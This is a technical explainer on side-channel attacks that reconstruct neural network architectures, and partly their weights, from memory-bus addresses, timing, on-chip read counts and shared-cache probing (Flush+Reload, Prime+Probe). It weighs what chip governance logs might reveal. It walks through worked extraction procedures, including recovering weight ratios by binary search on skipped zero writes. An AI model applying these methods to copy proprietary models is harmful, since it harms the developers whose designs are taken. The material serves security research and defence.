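# Recovering neural network architecture from memory traffic, timing and emissions, and what it means for AI governance logs

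## Why a neural network leaves a trace in memory and time

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a series of arithmetic steps called layers. When it runs, the processor fetches numbers from memory and writes others back, each layer takes a certain amount of time, and the circuits draw power and give off weak radio signals as they switch. Each of these is a side channel, an observable by-product that carries information about the computation. Since 2018, security researchers have used side channels to work out the design of a network without access to its code or to the numbers it learned in training.

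### Architecture and weights

A network's architecture is the number, types, order, connections and dimensions of its layers. Its weights are the numbers it learns in training and uses in every computation. Two networks with the same architecture can do quite different jobs because their weights differ.

In the simplest kind of layer, the fully connected layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. A convolutional layer, the usual building block for image recognition, instead slides small grids of weights (filters) across the image, so that each output depends only on a small neighbourhood and the same filter serves every position. A few whole numbers fix its shape: the height H and width of the input, the number of input channels C (three for a colour picture), the height R and width of the filters, the number of filters M, and the stride U, which is how far the filter moves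 at each step. The height E of the output then follows from a formula that Sze, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks*, give for the case without padding at the edges:

E = (H − R + U) / U

AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image recognition contest in 2012, takes pictures of 227 by 227 pixels. Its first layer applies 96 filters of 11 by 11 with a stride of 4, so each side of the output measures (227 − 11 + 4) / 4 = 55, and the layer has 96 × 3 × 11 × 11 = 34,848 weights. The architecture includes all of these figures but not the values of the weights. A full description would also list the pooling layers, which shrink the grid; the activation functions, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero; and any shortcuts that skip layers.

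The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, is more uniform. It splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each token by a list of numbers whose length, d, is the model's width. Each transformer layer has two parts. The attention part multiplies each token's list by weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value, compares the query with the keys of other tokens, and mixes their values accordingly, usually in several parallel "heads". The feed-forward part uses larger matrices to widen the result and then bring it back to width d. In the classic layout, attention has four d × d matrices and the feed-forward part has two d × 4d matrices, for a total of 12d² weights per layer. With d = 4,096 and 32 layers, that is about 6.4 billion weights.

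The number of layers, the width, the number of heads, the feed-forward width and the vocabulary size describe most of a plain transformer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward block with many, called experts, and sends each token through only some of them. Describing it therefore takes two more numbers, the number of experts and the number each token passes through. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives 256 experts for DeepSeek-V3.

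### How one layer runs

Processors keep data in a hierarchy of memories, as *Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes. Registers are at the top, beside the arithmetic units. The next level is the cache, a small, fast on-chip memory that holds recently used data and that several users may share. The large off-chip memory is below the cache; it is made of DRAM, and the processor reaches it over a bus. Accelerators (chips built for neural network arithmetic, such as GPUs and Google's TPUs) mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast, stacked form of DRAM.

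A large network does not fit in a chip's own memory. Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid this problem by filling whole chips with memory, but language models outgrew it, and Ma and Patterson recount that both companies later had to add external DRAM. An accelerator therefore works through a layer in blocks, or tiles. It loads a tile of weights and a tile of inputs, multiplies and adds, and moves to the next tile. It writes each completed result back to memory, and the next layer reads it as input. On CPUs and GPUs, software usually recasts fully connected and convolutional layers as general matrix multiplication (GEMM), and most of the work in a transformer already has that form. On a GPU, each operation runs as a kernel, a single launched program that typically carries out one layer or a few fused operations.

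The traffic follows from the dimensions. For a fully connected layer with Cᵢ inputs and Cₒ outputs, *Hardware and Software Optimizations for Accelerating Deep Neural Networks* (2020) counts the transfers as

Cᵢ × Cₒ + Cᵢ × Cₒ + Cₒ

for inputs loaded, weights loaded and outputs written. The first term is so large because the formula has the processor fetch all the inputs afresh for every output; if they stay in cache, it falls to Cᵢ. Suppose that they do, and that a layer has 4,096 inputs, 1,000 outputs and four bytes per number. The accelerator reads 16,384 bytes of inputs and 16,384,000 bytes of weights, and writes 4,000 bytes. An observer who sees all three volumes and guesses the four bytes can divide back to the dimensions, and the weights confirm the answer. The weight volume alone would fit 4,096 × 1,000 but also 2,048 × 2,000 and many other pairs. The architectures that remain consistent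 with the measurements form the candidate set, and most attacks are attempts to shrink it.

Caching complicates this because an outside observer sees only the traffic that leaves the chip. Sze and colleagues calculate that AlexNet, which needs 724 million multiply-and-add operations per image, would require nearly 3 billion DRAM accesses if nothing stayed on the chip and 61 million in the best case. A trace therefore mixes the effects of the architecture with those of how the hardware schedules it.

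### Volume, order and duration

Even crude measurements of the volume of memory traffic can reveal a good deal about a network's layers. In *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators*, Banerjee, Wei and colleagues (2021) built an accelerator on a reprogrammable chip and added a counter that recorded how many bytes the accelerator read from memory, but not the addresses. They sampled the counter 250,000 times a second while running six image-classification networks. Tile sizes and tile counts varied with each layer's filters, height, width and channels, so layers of different shapes produced different bursts of traffic. Given the correct boundaries between layers, their best classifier identified 95.3% of the layers from this traffic. Using only the duration of each layer, they could identify 82.6% of the layers, and every layer of the two smallest networks.

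Finding the boundaries was harder. In ResNet-50, a deeper network with many short layers, about two-thirds of the boundaries the method reported were false.

A full memory trace lists memory accesses in time order, giving the address and time of each and whether it was a read or a write. The addresses show the boundary between two layers when the second layer begins by reading the region the first wrote to. Hua, Zhang and Suh used this pattern in 2018 to reconstruct networks from an accelerator's memory accesses.

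Duration follows size as well. *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels*, a 2018 paper of that title, reports that execution time grows linearly with the number of multiplications in a fully connected layer and with the number of layers in a network. In language models the link runs through memory. They first process the whole prompt at once (prefill) and then produce the answer one token at a time (decode), and in decode the accelerator has to read the weights again for every token. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) gives the example of a model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each, which moves 140 GB of weights per token against less than 1.4 GB of other data. For a single user this puts a ceiling on speed, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

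T ≈ B / S

where T is the maximum number of tokens per second, B the memory bandwidth and S the size of the weights in bytes. The formula also works in reverse. Someone who knows the chip and can count tokens gets an upper limit on the weights read per token.

GPUs can run well below this limit, though. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports measurements of models with 7 to 8 billion weights on four NVIDIA GPUs, each serving one user at a time. The slowest GPU, the L4, reached about 81% of its peak memory bandwidth, while the H100 reached only 27%. If a model produces 60 tokens a second on an H100, whose peak is 3,350 GB per second, the ceiling formula allows up to 56 GB of weights. At 27% of peak, the formula gives about 15 GB, which is the size of a model with 7 to 8 billion weights at two bytes each. An observer who relied only on the data sheet's peak bandwidth would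 overestimate the model's size by a factor of nearly four.

Most attacks therefore begin with profiling, in which the attacker records traces of known networks on similar hardware and uses them to interpret the unknown trace. Banerjee and colleagues generously assume that the attacker has already profiled every possible layer and tile configuration. Commercial serving makes the attack harder still. *BOOST* (2026) describes GPUs running hundreds of groups of threads at once under layers of scheduling software, so the memory system receives a complex pattern of requests rather than requests from one layer after another.

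### What the input changes

The trace is useful partly because it stays mostly the same whatever photograph or question the network is given. Matrix multiplication performs the same steps on the same addresses whatever the numbers are, unless the hardware does something special such as skipping zeros. Sze and colleagues point out that the processing involves no randomness and that the sizes are known before the program starts, so a compiler can plan the data movement in advance. An observer can record several runs on different inputs and expect the traces to agree.

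In *Privado*, Grover, Tople and colleagues (2018) studied neural network operations whose memory accesses do depend on the input. The networks ran inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area meant to keep code and data secret from the machine's owner and to prove what is running. Matrix multiplication, whose accesses do not depend on the input, made up over 90% of the computation. But common software implements ReLU and max-pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small window) with a branch that writes to an address only if a value passes a test. Grover and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the resulting access patterns. It predicted the category of an encrypted picture with 97% accuracy for handwritten digits and 71% for small colour photographs, not far below the networks' own 99% and 79%.

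That leak exposes the input, but the same kind of branch can also expose the network's design. Activation functions differ in timing, and *CSI Neural Network* (2018) uses those differences to tell them apart.

Transformers depart from the rule in two further ways. They store the keys and values of earlier tokens in a "KV cache" that grows with the length of the text, so traffic depends on a conversation's length even where it does not depend on its content. In a mixture-of-experts model, the accelerator also fetches different experts' weights depending on the token.

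### Three places to observe from

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), a survey of the field, classifies attacks by the source of the leak (cache, memory, timing, power, electromagnetic emissions, or a GPU's switching between users), whether the attacker only watches or also interferes, whether the attacker needs physical access or can work remotely, the type of hardware, and the target (architecture, weights or inputs). *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a coarser division into software and hardware side channels, with memory access patterns appearing in both categories. The observer's position is a more useful distinction for judging what they could learn.

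The first position is on the bus between the processor and its memory. Observing traffic there requires physical access to the wiring or control of the machine's system software. Encryption hides the contents of memory but not necessarily the addresses, and even when the addresses are encrypted, an observer can still measure the volume of traffic over time. Physical probing is difficult on current AI chips because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in the same package as the processor, with no exposed board wiring between them. Monitoring through system software is easier. Banerjee and colleagues note that cloud providers already collect each customer's memory-bus use to balance load.

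Sharing the processor requires much less, because an attacker can rent time on the same machine, run an ordinary program and measure how long its own memory accesses take. A slow access suggests that the other user has displaced the attacker's data from the shared cache, and a drop in available bandwidth suggests that the other user is loading weights. It is hard to get onto the right machine and then to distinguish these signals from noise. Zhao and colleagues also mention virtualisation, the software separation between cloud customers, as a barrier.

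The third position is usually beside the machine, with a probe on the power line or near the chip to pick up its emissions, although Mohammadi and colleagues also list remote power attacks on reprogrammable chips in the cloud. A single recording may be enough to pick out the network's layers by eye, because convolutions produce long repetitive patterns and activation functions do not. But recovering the weights this way takes hundreds to millions of recordings on known inputs.

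Most of the evidence from all three positions concerns convolutional networks. As late as 2025 Mohammadi and colleagues described transformers as largely unexplored.

### Why developers keep the design secret

Grover and colleagues treat the architecture as public and protect only the weights and the users' data, which is reasonable for a company that runs a published design. In the same year, *CSI Neural Network* observed that architectures were becoming proprietary. Mohammadi and colleagues count them as intellectual property, the product of expert work and long experiment, and cite an estimate of over $100 million for training large models such as GPT-4. Much of that money goes into producing the weights, so a competitor who learned only the architecture would avoid the search for a good design but would still have to pay for training.

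Recovering the architecture most directly gives an outsider a better start on copying the network. In the procedure Banerjee and colleagues describe, the attacker sets up an untrained network with the recovered dimensions, sends the original many inputs, and trains the copy on the original's answers until it is about as accurate. The copy is usually called a substitute model. The attacker can also search it for adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that cause a wrong answer, and then try them on the original. Mohammadi and colleagues rate knowledge of the architecture as more relevant to copying, to this kind of evasion and to poisoning (corrupting the training data) than to finding out whose records were in the training set.

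Under proposals to monitor AI chips, the chips' operator might give a verifier some of the same measurements in a governance log, a record of chip activity used to check compliance with a rule or agreement. How much of a network's architecture could the verifier, or anyone else who obtained the log, reconstruct from it? Would that be enough to check the rule without revealing the design?

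## 2018: reading an encrypted accelerator's memory accesses

*Reverse Engineering Convolutional Neural Networks Through Side-channel Information Leaks* (Hua, Zhang and Suh, Design Automation Conference, 2018) showed that an observer can work out the design of a convolutional network from an accelerator's memory accesses, even if the accelerator encrypts everything it stores. Much of the later research on memory traces either adapts this method or tries to stop it.

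### What encryption leaves visible

Zuo, Hua and colleagues (2021) point out in *SEALing Neural Network Models in Encrypted Deep Learning Accelerators* that, without encryption, anyone who taps the wires between the accelerator and its memory can copy the entire network and has little need to reconstruct it. Designers of secure accelerators therefore encrypt each block of data before it leaves the chip. The usual scheme mixes a secret key with the block's address and a version number that goes up at every write, so the same numbers look different each time the chip stores them. A short authentication code stored with each block lets the chip detect tampering.

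None of this hides the address. The memory needs it to read or write the right location, so in an ordinary design the processor sends the address unencrypted.

Hua and colleagues assume an attacker who sees the address and time of every off-chip memory access, and whether it is a read or a write, but cannot see inside the chip or decrypt the data. The attacker can also run the network on their own inputs, and so knows the input's dimensions.

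*Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, by Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava, describes a commercial setting for these assumptions. A company lets a customer run its network on the customer's machine but wants to keep the design secret. The customer records what goes to and from memory without interfering with the computation. Someone holding a complete memory log is in a similar position.

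### Finding the layers and measuring them

Hua and colleagues identify the start of each new layer by a read-after-write dependency, which is the chip's first read from a memory region it has just written.

Suppose an accelerator writes to addresses 200,000 to 243,263 and then begins to read from address 200,000. This means a new layer has started. If each number takes up one address, as Liu and colleagues assume for simplicity, the previous layer produced 43,264 outputs.

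Reads need more sorting than writes, because a layer reads both its inputs and its weights. Mohammadi and colleagues describe how the attacker separates the two by their location in memory. The weights are in a region that the accelerator only reads, and the inputs are in the region that an earlier layer wrote or, for the first layer, where the attacker's own image was stored. Each kind of data occupies one continuous stretch of memory, whose length gives the number of values.

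Counting distinct addresses measures a layer's size much better than counting bytes of traffic. An accelerator that works in tiles may fetch the same input several times, which inflates the byte count by an amount that depends on the hardware's schedule. After this step, the attacker knows the sizes of each layer's inputs, weights and outputs, and how long the layer took.

### From three sizes to a layer's dimensions

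The three numbers are products of the dimensions the attacker wants. Take a convolutional layer with a square input of height H and C channels, and M filters of R by R that move with stride U. Many layers also add P rows and columns of zeros along each edge of the input, which is called padding. With E for the height of the output grid, the equations are

inputs = H² × C

weights = R² × C × M

outputs = E² × M

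E = (H − R + 2P) / U + 1

rounding down where the division is not exact. If a pooling layer follows, the accelerator usually shrinks the grid before writing it to memory, and the attacker sees only the smaller version. With a pooling window of R′ and a pooling stride of U′, the height of the grid in memory is

E′ = (E − R′) / U′ + 1

and E′ takes the place of E in the count of outputs.

Every unknown is a whole number, which rules out most combinations. Liu and colleagues add a few limits that hold in sensible designs: the stride is no larger than the filter, the filter is no wider than half the input, and the padding is smaller than the filter. Pooling has similar limits.

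Fully connected layers are easier to recover because their number of weights equals the number of inputs times the number of outputs. This identifies the layer's type and gives its dimensions. AlexNet's first fully connected layer, for example, has 9,216 inputs, 4,096 outputs and 9,216 × 4,096 = 37,748,736 weights.

AlexNet's second convolutional layer is a good example of how far the equations go. Its input is a 27 × 27 grid with 96 channels, and the trace contains 614,400 weights and 43,264 outputs. Dividing the weights by the 96 channels gives R² × M = 6,400. The outputs give E′² × M = 43,264. Dividing the second equation by the first removes M:

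(E′ / R)² = 6.76, so E′ = 2.6 × R

E′ is a whole number only if R is a multiple of 5, and R cannot exceed half of 27, so R must be 5 or 10. If the filters are 5 × 5, there are 256 of them and the output is 13 × 13, which is AlexNet's real design. If the filters are 10 × 10, there are 64 of them and the output is 26 × 26.

Counting the addresses more precisely would not distinguish these two, because both products stay the same if a designer doubles the width of the filters and of the output while using a quarter as many filters.

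### What timing adds

Hua and colleagues next compare the duration of each layer with the number of multiplications that a candidate would need. In a convolution, the accelerator uses every weight once for each position in the output grid before pooling, so

multiplications = E² × weights

The attacker already knows the number of weights, so timing adds only one fact about each layer that the addresses did not contain, the approximate size of the grid before pooling.

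For AlexNet's second layer, this rules out some designs but not others. The table compares the real layer with the 10 × 10 alternative and a third design that also satisfies the size equations.

| | Real layer | 10 × 10 alternative | Stride-2 alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 256 of 5 × 5 | 64 of 10 × 10 | 256 of 5 × 5 |
| Stride and padding | 1 and 2 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 1 |
| Grid before pooling | 27 × 27 | 26 × 26 | 13 × 13 |
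| Pooling | 3 × 3, stride 2 | none | none |
| Output in memory | 13 × 13 × 256 | 26 × 26 × 64 | 13 × 13 × 256 |
| Output values | 43,264 | 43,264 | 43,264 |
| Weights | 614,400 | 614,400 | 614,400 |
| Multiplications | 448 million | 415 million | 104 million |

The stride-2 design would finish in roughly a quarter of the time, so the attacker can rule it out. The 10 × 10 design needs only about 7% fewer multiplications than the real layer. Execution time does not follow the multiplication count closely enough to separate the two, so Hua and colleagues keep both as candidates.

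This test works only if the running time depends mainly on arithmetic. All three designs read the same inputs and weights and write the same number of outputs, so on an accelerator that spends most of its time waiting for memory, they could take almost equally long. An observer could then learn little from the timing about which one was running.

### Twenty-four versions of AlexNet

Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the dimensions chosen for one layer restrict the options for the next. If the second layer's output is 13 × 13 × 256, the third layer must use 3 × 3 filters with stride 1; if it is 26 × 26 × 64, the third layer must use 6 × 6 filters with stride 2. Both combinations give the third layer 884,736 weights, a 13 × 13 × 384 output and the same number of multiplications, so the third layer's timing cannot distinguish them.

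The first layer has two versions, which differ only in padding and pooling window size. The second and third layers together have two, the fourth has one, and the fifth has six. Multiplying 2 × 2 × 1 × 6 gives the 24 candidates that Hua and colleagues report.

The fifth layer has so many versions because a fully connected layer comes next. A fully connected layer reads its input as a flat list of 9,216 numbers, which could come from a 6 × 6 × 256 grid or a 12 × 12 × 64 one. Three of the six published versions have 1,024 filters of 3 × 3, which would mean 3,538,944 weights, four times as many as the real layer has. Either those entries contain an error or the paper's test was looser than its equations. Applying the equations strictly would leave 12 candidates.

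Apart from those three entries, every candidate for a given layer has the same number of weights, because the attacker measured that number directly. Someone who only wants to know the network's size can therefore get it from the trace without choosing between the candidates.

### Training the candidates

An attacker who wants a working copy has to choose among the candidate architectures. Hua and colleagues build and train each one, then compare their accuracy on images outside the training set. They reason that a company is unlikely to have deployed a poor design, so the candidates that learn badly are probably wrong.

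The 24 candidate structures for AlexNet ranged from 46.5% to 58.8% accuracy. The original structure appears to have reached 57.3%, behind three of the alternatives, so an attacker who chose the most accurate candidate would have chosen the wrong one.

That result is good enough for a thief. Liu and colleagues likewise say of the method in general that the attacker may not recover the exact original but still gets an accurate classifier modelled on it. The result is weaker for anyone who needs to establish which design a machine actually ran, because accuracy is evidence about what a competent designer would have chosen. Evidence about the computation itself comes from the addresses and times.

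Training is also the step that takes the most computation. Liu and colleagues wrote a simulator that generates memory traces and repeated the attack on four small networks, with four, five, seven and eight layers. The equations left 4, 6, 1 and 8 feasible structures respectively, so the number does not simply rise with depth. The simulated traces were ideal, with one number per address and no other traffic, and real recordings would be less tidy.

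### SqueezeNet and repeated modules

Hua and colleagues also tried SqueezeNet, which reaches about the same accuracy as AlexNet with a fiftieth of the weights, though its layout is more complicated than AlexNet's plain chain of layers. It has a convolutional layer at each end and eight "fire modules" between them. In each module, a layer of 1 × 1 filters reduces the number of channels. A second layer of 1 × 1 filters and a layer of 3 × 3 filters both take the result as input, and the accelerator joins their outputs. Three bypass paths also carry data past a module and add it back in later.

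The same read-after-write test finds these connections. Two layers that read the same earlier output form a branch. A read from a region that the chip wrote several layers earlier indicates a bypass. Identifying a bypass this way assumes that the accelerator performs the addition as a separate step and loads both sets of numbers from memory, as the software frameworks Caffe and TensorFlow did.

The dimensions were harder to determine than the connections. Hua and colleagues counted 329 valid combinations, and training them all would take a lot of computation. To narrow the list, they assumed that all the fire modules have the same structure, since designers of large networks commonly repeat one block many times. That assumption leaves one possible configuration for the modules, one for the last convolutional layer and nine for the first layer, so nine candidates remain.

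They trained the nine candidates for only three passes through the training data, while the original designers used about 70. The candidates already differed clearly in accuracy, which suggests that an attacker can discard weak ones early and avoid most of the training computation.

This result depended mostly on the assumption that modules repeat, which came from knowledge of how people build networks. The assumption would hold well for a transformer, which usually repeats the same layer dozens of times, but it could mislead an observer if the designer had deliberately varied the blocks.

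### Conditions the method depends on

The reconstruction depends on the chip writing each layer's output to off-chip memory and reading it back. AlexNet's second layer produces 43,264 numbers, or about 173 kilobytes at four bytes each. A data-centre GPU's cache can hold many times that amount. If the output stays in the cache, the next layer can read it without traffic on the memory bus, and the boundary between the two layers disappears from the trace. Fusing several layers into one kernel also hides the boundaries between them.

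The attacker also needs a full trace with addresses precise enough to show where each region begins and ends. A log of only total bytes per second would not be enough for this method. If several jobs shared the chip, the attacker would have to separate their accesses before looking for layers.

Both networks were small image classifiers that processed one layer after another, with dimensions drawn from a fairly narrow range. Mohammadi and colleagues say the attack reduced the possible designs for AlexNet from an intractable number to 24. That is fair, but conventions of the time, such as square filters and pooling windows of two to four, helped narrow the options. Later work, including some by Liu and colleagues, has tried to defeat the attack by shuffling addresses and adding false accesses.

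### Weights from the zeros that the chip skips

The method described so far recovers only the architecture, because the memory addresses don't depend on the weights. Hua and colleagues found an exception in accelerators that save bandwidth by leaving out zeros.

After ReLU, a large share of a layer's outputs are zero, and several accelerator designs do not write these zeros to memory. In these designs, the number of writes depends on how many outputs are positive, and encryption does not hide the number of writes.

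An attacker who can choose the input can exploit this. In the simplest case the attacker sends a picture that is zero everywhere except at one pixel, positioned so that a particular output depends on a single weight w. If the pixel has the value x, and b is the filter's bias (a learned constant that the layer adds to each sum), the output is

max(0, w × x + b)

The accelerator writes this output when w × x + b is above zero and skips it otherwise. The attacker raises or lowers x until the write appears or disappears. At the crossing point x*, w × x* + b = 0, and therefore

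w / b = −1 / x*

Suppose the weight is −0.125 and the bias is 0.5. The chip writes the sum at x = 3, where it is 0.125, but not at x = 5, where it is −0.125. The sum is zero at x = 4, so the weight is −0.25 times the bias. The attacker finds this zero point by binary search, which halves the interval on each run, so twenty runs narrow it about a millionfold.

Repeating this for the other weights gives each one as a multiple of the same bias, so the attacker then knows the filter except for one common factor. Mohammadi and colleagues report that Hua and colleagues recovered these ratios very precisely. The attack needs only a record of memory writes.

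Recovering weights this way requires control of the input and many repeated runs, and someone reading a log of a network's normal operation has neither. They would see the number of writes vary from one picture to the next, which carries some information about the pictures but does not isolate a weight. An accelerator that always writes its zeros to memory does not have this leak.

### Watching the traffic inside the chip

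Hua and colleagues could not distinguish between the remaining candidate architectures because some of the information they needed never left the chip. In *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*, Weerasena and Mishra (2023) placed the observer inside the chip, on the connections between the accelerator's shared buffer and its arithmetic units.

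They studied a type of chip common in phones, cameras and sensors. It spreads its arithmetic over many processing elements, each with its own small memory, and neighbouring elements pass data to one another. The aim is to fetch each number from the buffer as few times as possible. In a weight-stationary design, an element loads a weight and uses it for every multiplication that needs it before loading another. In an output-stationary design, an element keeps the running total for one output until it is complete.

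Because this reuse follows strict rules, the number of reads in each clock cycle is informative. The attacker counts reads and writes for the first few cycles of a layer and collects totals for the whole layer. For output-stationary chips, the attacker also needs the addresses of the first two weights. The attacker must know the dimensions of the network's input and the accelerator's design, including how many processing elements it has and how it assigns work to them.

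AlexNet's second layer shows how much the extra information helps the attacker. Weerasena and Mishra ran it on a weight-stationary accelerator with four rows of 12 elements. The chip reads each weight once, so the total is again 614,400. The attacker starts with nine possible pairs of filter width and filter count, from 1,600 filters of 2 × 2 to a single filter of 80 × 80, and eliminates pairs as follows.

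- In the first cycle the chip reads 40 weights and 10 inputs, so four rows are active with 10 elements each. The chip only loads complete rows of a filter, so a filter that fits must have a width that divides 10. That rules out widths of 4 and 8.
- The number of input reads returns to its starting value after 27 cycles, when the chip has finished one row of the output. The output is therefore 27 wide.
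- In the second cycle the chip reads just two new inputs, because the elements pass the others along. With 5 × 5 filters, each row of elements handles two channels, so the filter has moved one step and the stride is 1. A width of 2 would give a fractional stride.
- For filters of 10 × 10 the stride would be 2, and reaching an output width of 27 would take a padding of 17.5. The larger filters fail in the same way.

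The only remaining configuration is 256 filters of 5 × 5, with stride 1 and padding 2. As a check, the layer should produce 27 × 27 × 256 = 186,624 outputs, which equals the number of partial sums the chip wrote minus the number it read back.

The width of 27 is decisive, but pooling reduces the grid to 13 before the data leave the chip. Hua and colleagues therefore had to estimate the earlier width from the layer's duration, and could not tell 27 from 26. An observer on the chip's internal connections can count the width directly.

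On an output-stationary chip, the attacker starts instead from the number of cycles spent on the first output. Each output needs R² × C multiplications, where R is the filter width and C is the number of input channels, and the accelerator broadcasts one weight per cycle. In AlexNet's first layer, the first output takes 363 cycles. The input has three channels, so R² = 121 and the filters are 11 × 11. The first two weight addresses are four apart, so the stride is four. The attacker then tries every padding from 0 to 10. With no padding, the output is 55 × 55, and dividing the 290,400 outputs by 55² gives 96 filters. No other padding gives a whole number of filters.

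Weerasena and Mishra recovered a single, correct structure for each of four networks: LeNet, an early model for reading handwritten digits; AlexNet; VGG-16, a deeper image classifier; and YOLOv2, which locates objects in pictures and has 23 convolutional layers. They simulated six accelerators, three of each type, and ran every network ten times. They also built two of the weight-stationary designs on a small reprogrammable chip and got the same results.

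Weerasena and Mishra compare the single structure they recover for AlexNet with the 24 candidates Hua and colleagues were left with. The comparison is not quite like for like, since the two attackers observe different things. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025), in a survey of attacks on machine learning hardware, sort adversaries by whether they can reach only the off-chip memory and bus, can attack structures on the chip, or can insert malicious circuits during design and manufacture. Hua and colleagues need access only to the bus, while Weerasena and Mishra need access inside the chip, which they gained in their hardware test by building two counting circuits into the design.

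They do mention an easier attack that doesn't require physical access to the hardware. Compromised firmware or a compromised host operating system could read the chip's performance counters and obtain the same totals and per-cycle counts. The counters would need to be very fine-grained, however, because the layer in the example runs for about 11.2 million cycles and the useful detail is in the first 27. A counter that reported once per layer would still give the totals, but not the width or the stride.

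The results also depend on assumptions about the network. Weerasena and Mishra assume that ReLU is the only activation function on the accelerator. They identify pooling by trying small windows first and accepting the first that fits, so they could misidentify an unusually large window. They also say that the method does not apply directly to sparse layers and, as it stands, cannot handle SqueezeNet, the network for which Hua and colleagues had nine candidates left.

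## 2018 to 2020: inferring layers from shared processor caches

Hua and colleagues had to record the traffic between a chip and its memory. In the same year, two other groups worked out network architectures using an ordinary program on the victim's computer, with no special privileges and no physical access to the hardware. Such a program times its own memory accesses to infer which pieces of code the victim has just run.

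### How one program detects another's cache use

Caches store data in small fixed-size pieces called cache lines. Each core of a typical CPU has its own small caches, and all the cores share a larger last-level cache. Reading a line from a cache is much faster than reading it from memory, so a program can time a read to find out where the line was.

Flush+Reload relies on code that the attacker and the victim share. Operating systems save memory by keeping one copy of a software library for all the programs that use it. The attacker chooses a line inside a library function, removes it from the cache with a standard instruction, waits briefly, and reads it. If the read is fast, another program has run that function during the wait. Repeating the cycle for several functions produces a timeline of the victim's calls to them.

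Prime+Probe works without shared code. The hardware assigns every memory address to one small group of cache slots, called a set. The attacker fills a set with their own data, waits, and reads the data back. A slow read means another program used an address in the same set and displaced some of the attacker's data. Many addresses belong to each set, so the attacker learns less from each measurement, and refilling a set takes longer than flushing one line. In *Cache Telepathy*, Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2020) still consider Prime+Probe more practical in the cloud, because most providers have disabled the merging of identical memory pages that Flush+Reload would need there.

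### Counting layers from function calls

Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018), in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Operating in the Presence of Cache Side-Channel Attacks*, applied Flush+Reload to TensorFlow, a widely used framework for building and running neural networks. They monitored ten of its functions. One marks the start of a query, which lets the attacker separate one run from the next, and another runs only during training. The other eight correspond to parts of a network, such as convolutions and pooling layers. TensorFlow calls the matching function once for each part, so the attacker can use the calls to count the layers of each type and find their order.

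The attacker doesn't need to send the network any inputs. Hong and colleagues give the example of a malicious browser extension that waits for an antivirus program to run its neural network and then records the calls.

They tested 13 image classifiers on a laptop processor with a 4 MB shared cache. The table gives the results for two of the classifiers, averaged over ten observations, each of a single query.

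| Part of the network | VGG19, actual | VGG19, observed | ResNet50, actual | ResNet50, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutions | 16 | 16.2 | 53 | 54.7 |
| Fully connected layers | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Softmax (turns scores into probabilities) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 18 | 18 | 49 | 48.9 |
| Max-pooling | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Average pooling | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Merges (adding two paths together) | 0 | 0.6 | 16 | 15.9 |
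| Bias additions | 19 | 18.7 | 50 | 49.8 |

The deviations add up to 1.1 for VGG19 and 2.3 for ResNet50, though the paper's text gives slightly higher averages of 2.6 and 3.1. Some errors arise when another process pushes the monitored line out of the cache before the attacker checks it, and others when the victim calls a function at the moment the attacker is reading it. The types and positions of the errors changed from run to run. Watching ten queries in a row did not help much; the convolution count for ResNet50 was still 54.5.

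Hong and colleagues used the order of the calls to rebuild ResNet50 from one forward pass (one run of the network on one input). ResNets are built from two standard kinds of block, one with four convolutions and one with three, and each block ends in a merge. The sequence matched an initial convolution, four of the larger blocks and twelve of the smaller ones, for a total of 1 + 4 × 4 + 12 × 3 = 53 convolutions. A few calls were wrong, but the blocks were still recognisable. In the abstract, they report that they also reconstructed VGG19 this way, but in the body of the paper they describe an error-free reconstruction of VGG16, a closely related network.

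This reconstruction is less complete than Hua and colleagues'. TensorFlow makes the same call for a convolution with 64 filters as for one with 2,048, so the trace gives the sequence of layers without their dimensions. An attacker can look up the dimensions of ResNet50 because its design is public, but would have only the sequence for an unpublished network.

### Recognising a published network

The eight counts are often enough to identify a known design. Hong and colleagues recorded each of the 13 networks 50 times and trained decision trees, classifiers that apply a series of yes-or-no tests, to identify the network from its counts. The best tree made no errors, and accuracy averaged 90.5% over the five rounds of testing. Average accuracy rose to 99.4% for identifying only the family (VGG, ResNet, DenseNet, Inception or MobileNet). The most useful counts were those of ReLUs, merges and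 convolutions.

These figures are for choosing among 13 networks that the classifier had already seen. The experiment included no unfamiliar networks, so it doesn't show whether the method would recognise one as new or mislabel it as the most similar known design.

Recognising a design can also help an attacker obtain the weights. Developers often take a published network with its trained weights, keep most layers fixed, and retrain only the last few for their own task. An attacker who observes the training can count the layers that are updated and so infer which stayed fixed. They can then download the weights of the fixed layers and, with some of the developer's training data, estimate the rest.

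The cache trace did not contain the weights. Hong and colleagues varied the inputs and the weights and found that the matrix multiplication code ran the same way each time. Mohammadi and colleagues write that cache attacks on CPUs recover both architecture and parameters, which overstates the result if "parameters" means weights.

The monitored TensorFlow functions run on the CPU whatever hardware does the arithmetic. Hong and colleagues therefore expect the attack to work when the layers run on GPUs, although they carried it out on a CPU. By the same reasoning, if the host computer kept a log that named each operation as the framework launched it, the log would contain the sequence the attack recovered, without the errors from measuring the cache.

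### Matrix dimensions from loop counts

Yan and colleagues obtained the dimensions as well, by monitoring the library that multiplies matrices. To run a convolution, software usually arranges the filters in one matrix and the relevant patches of the input in another. For M filters of R by R, C input channels and an output grid of height E, the multiplication has three dimensions:

number of filters = M

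length of each filter = C × R²

number of output positions = E²

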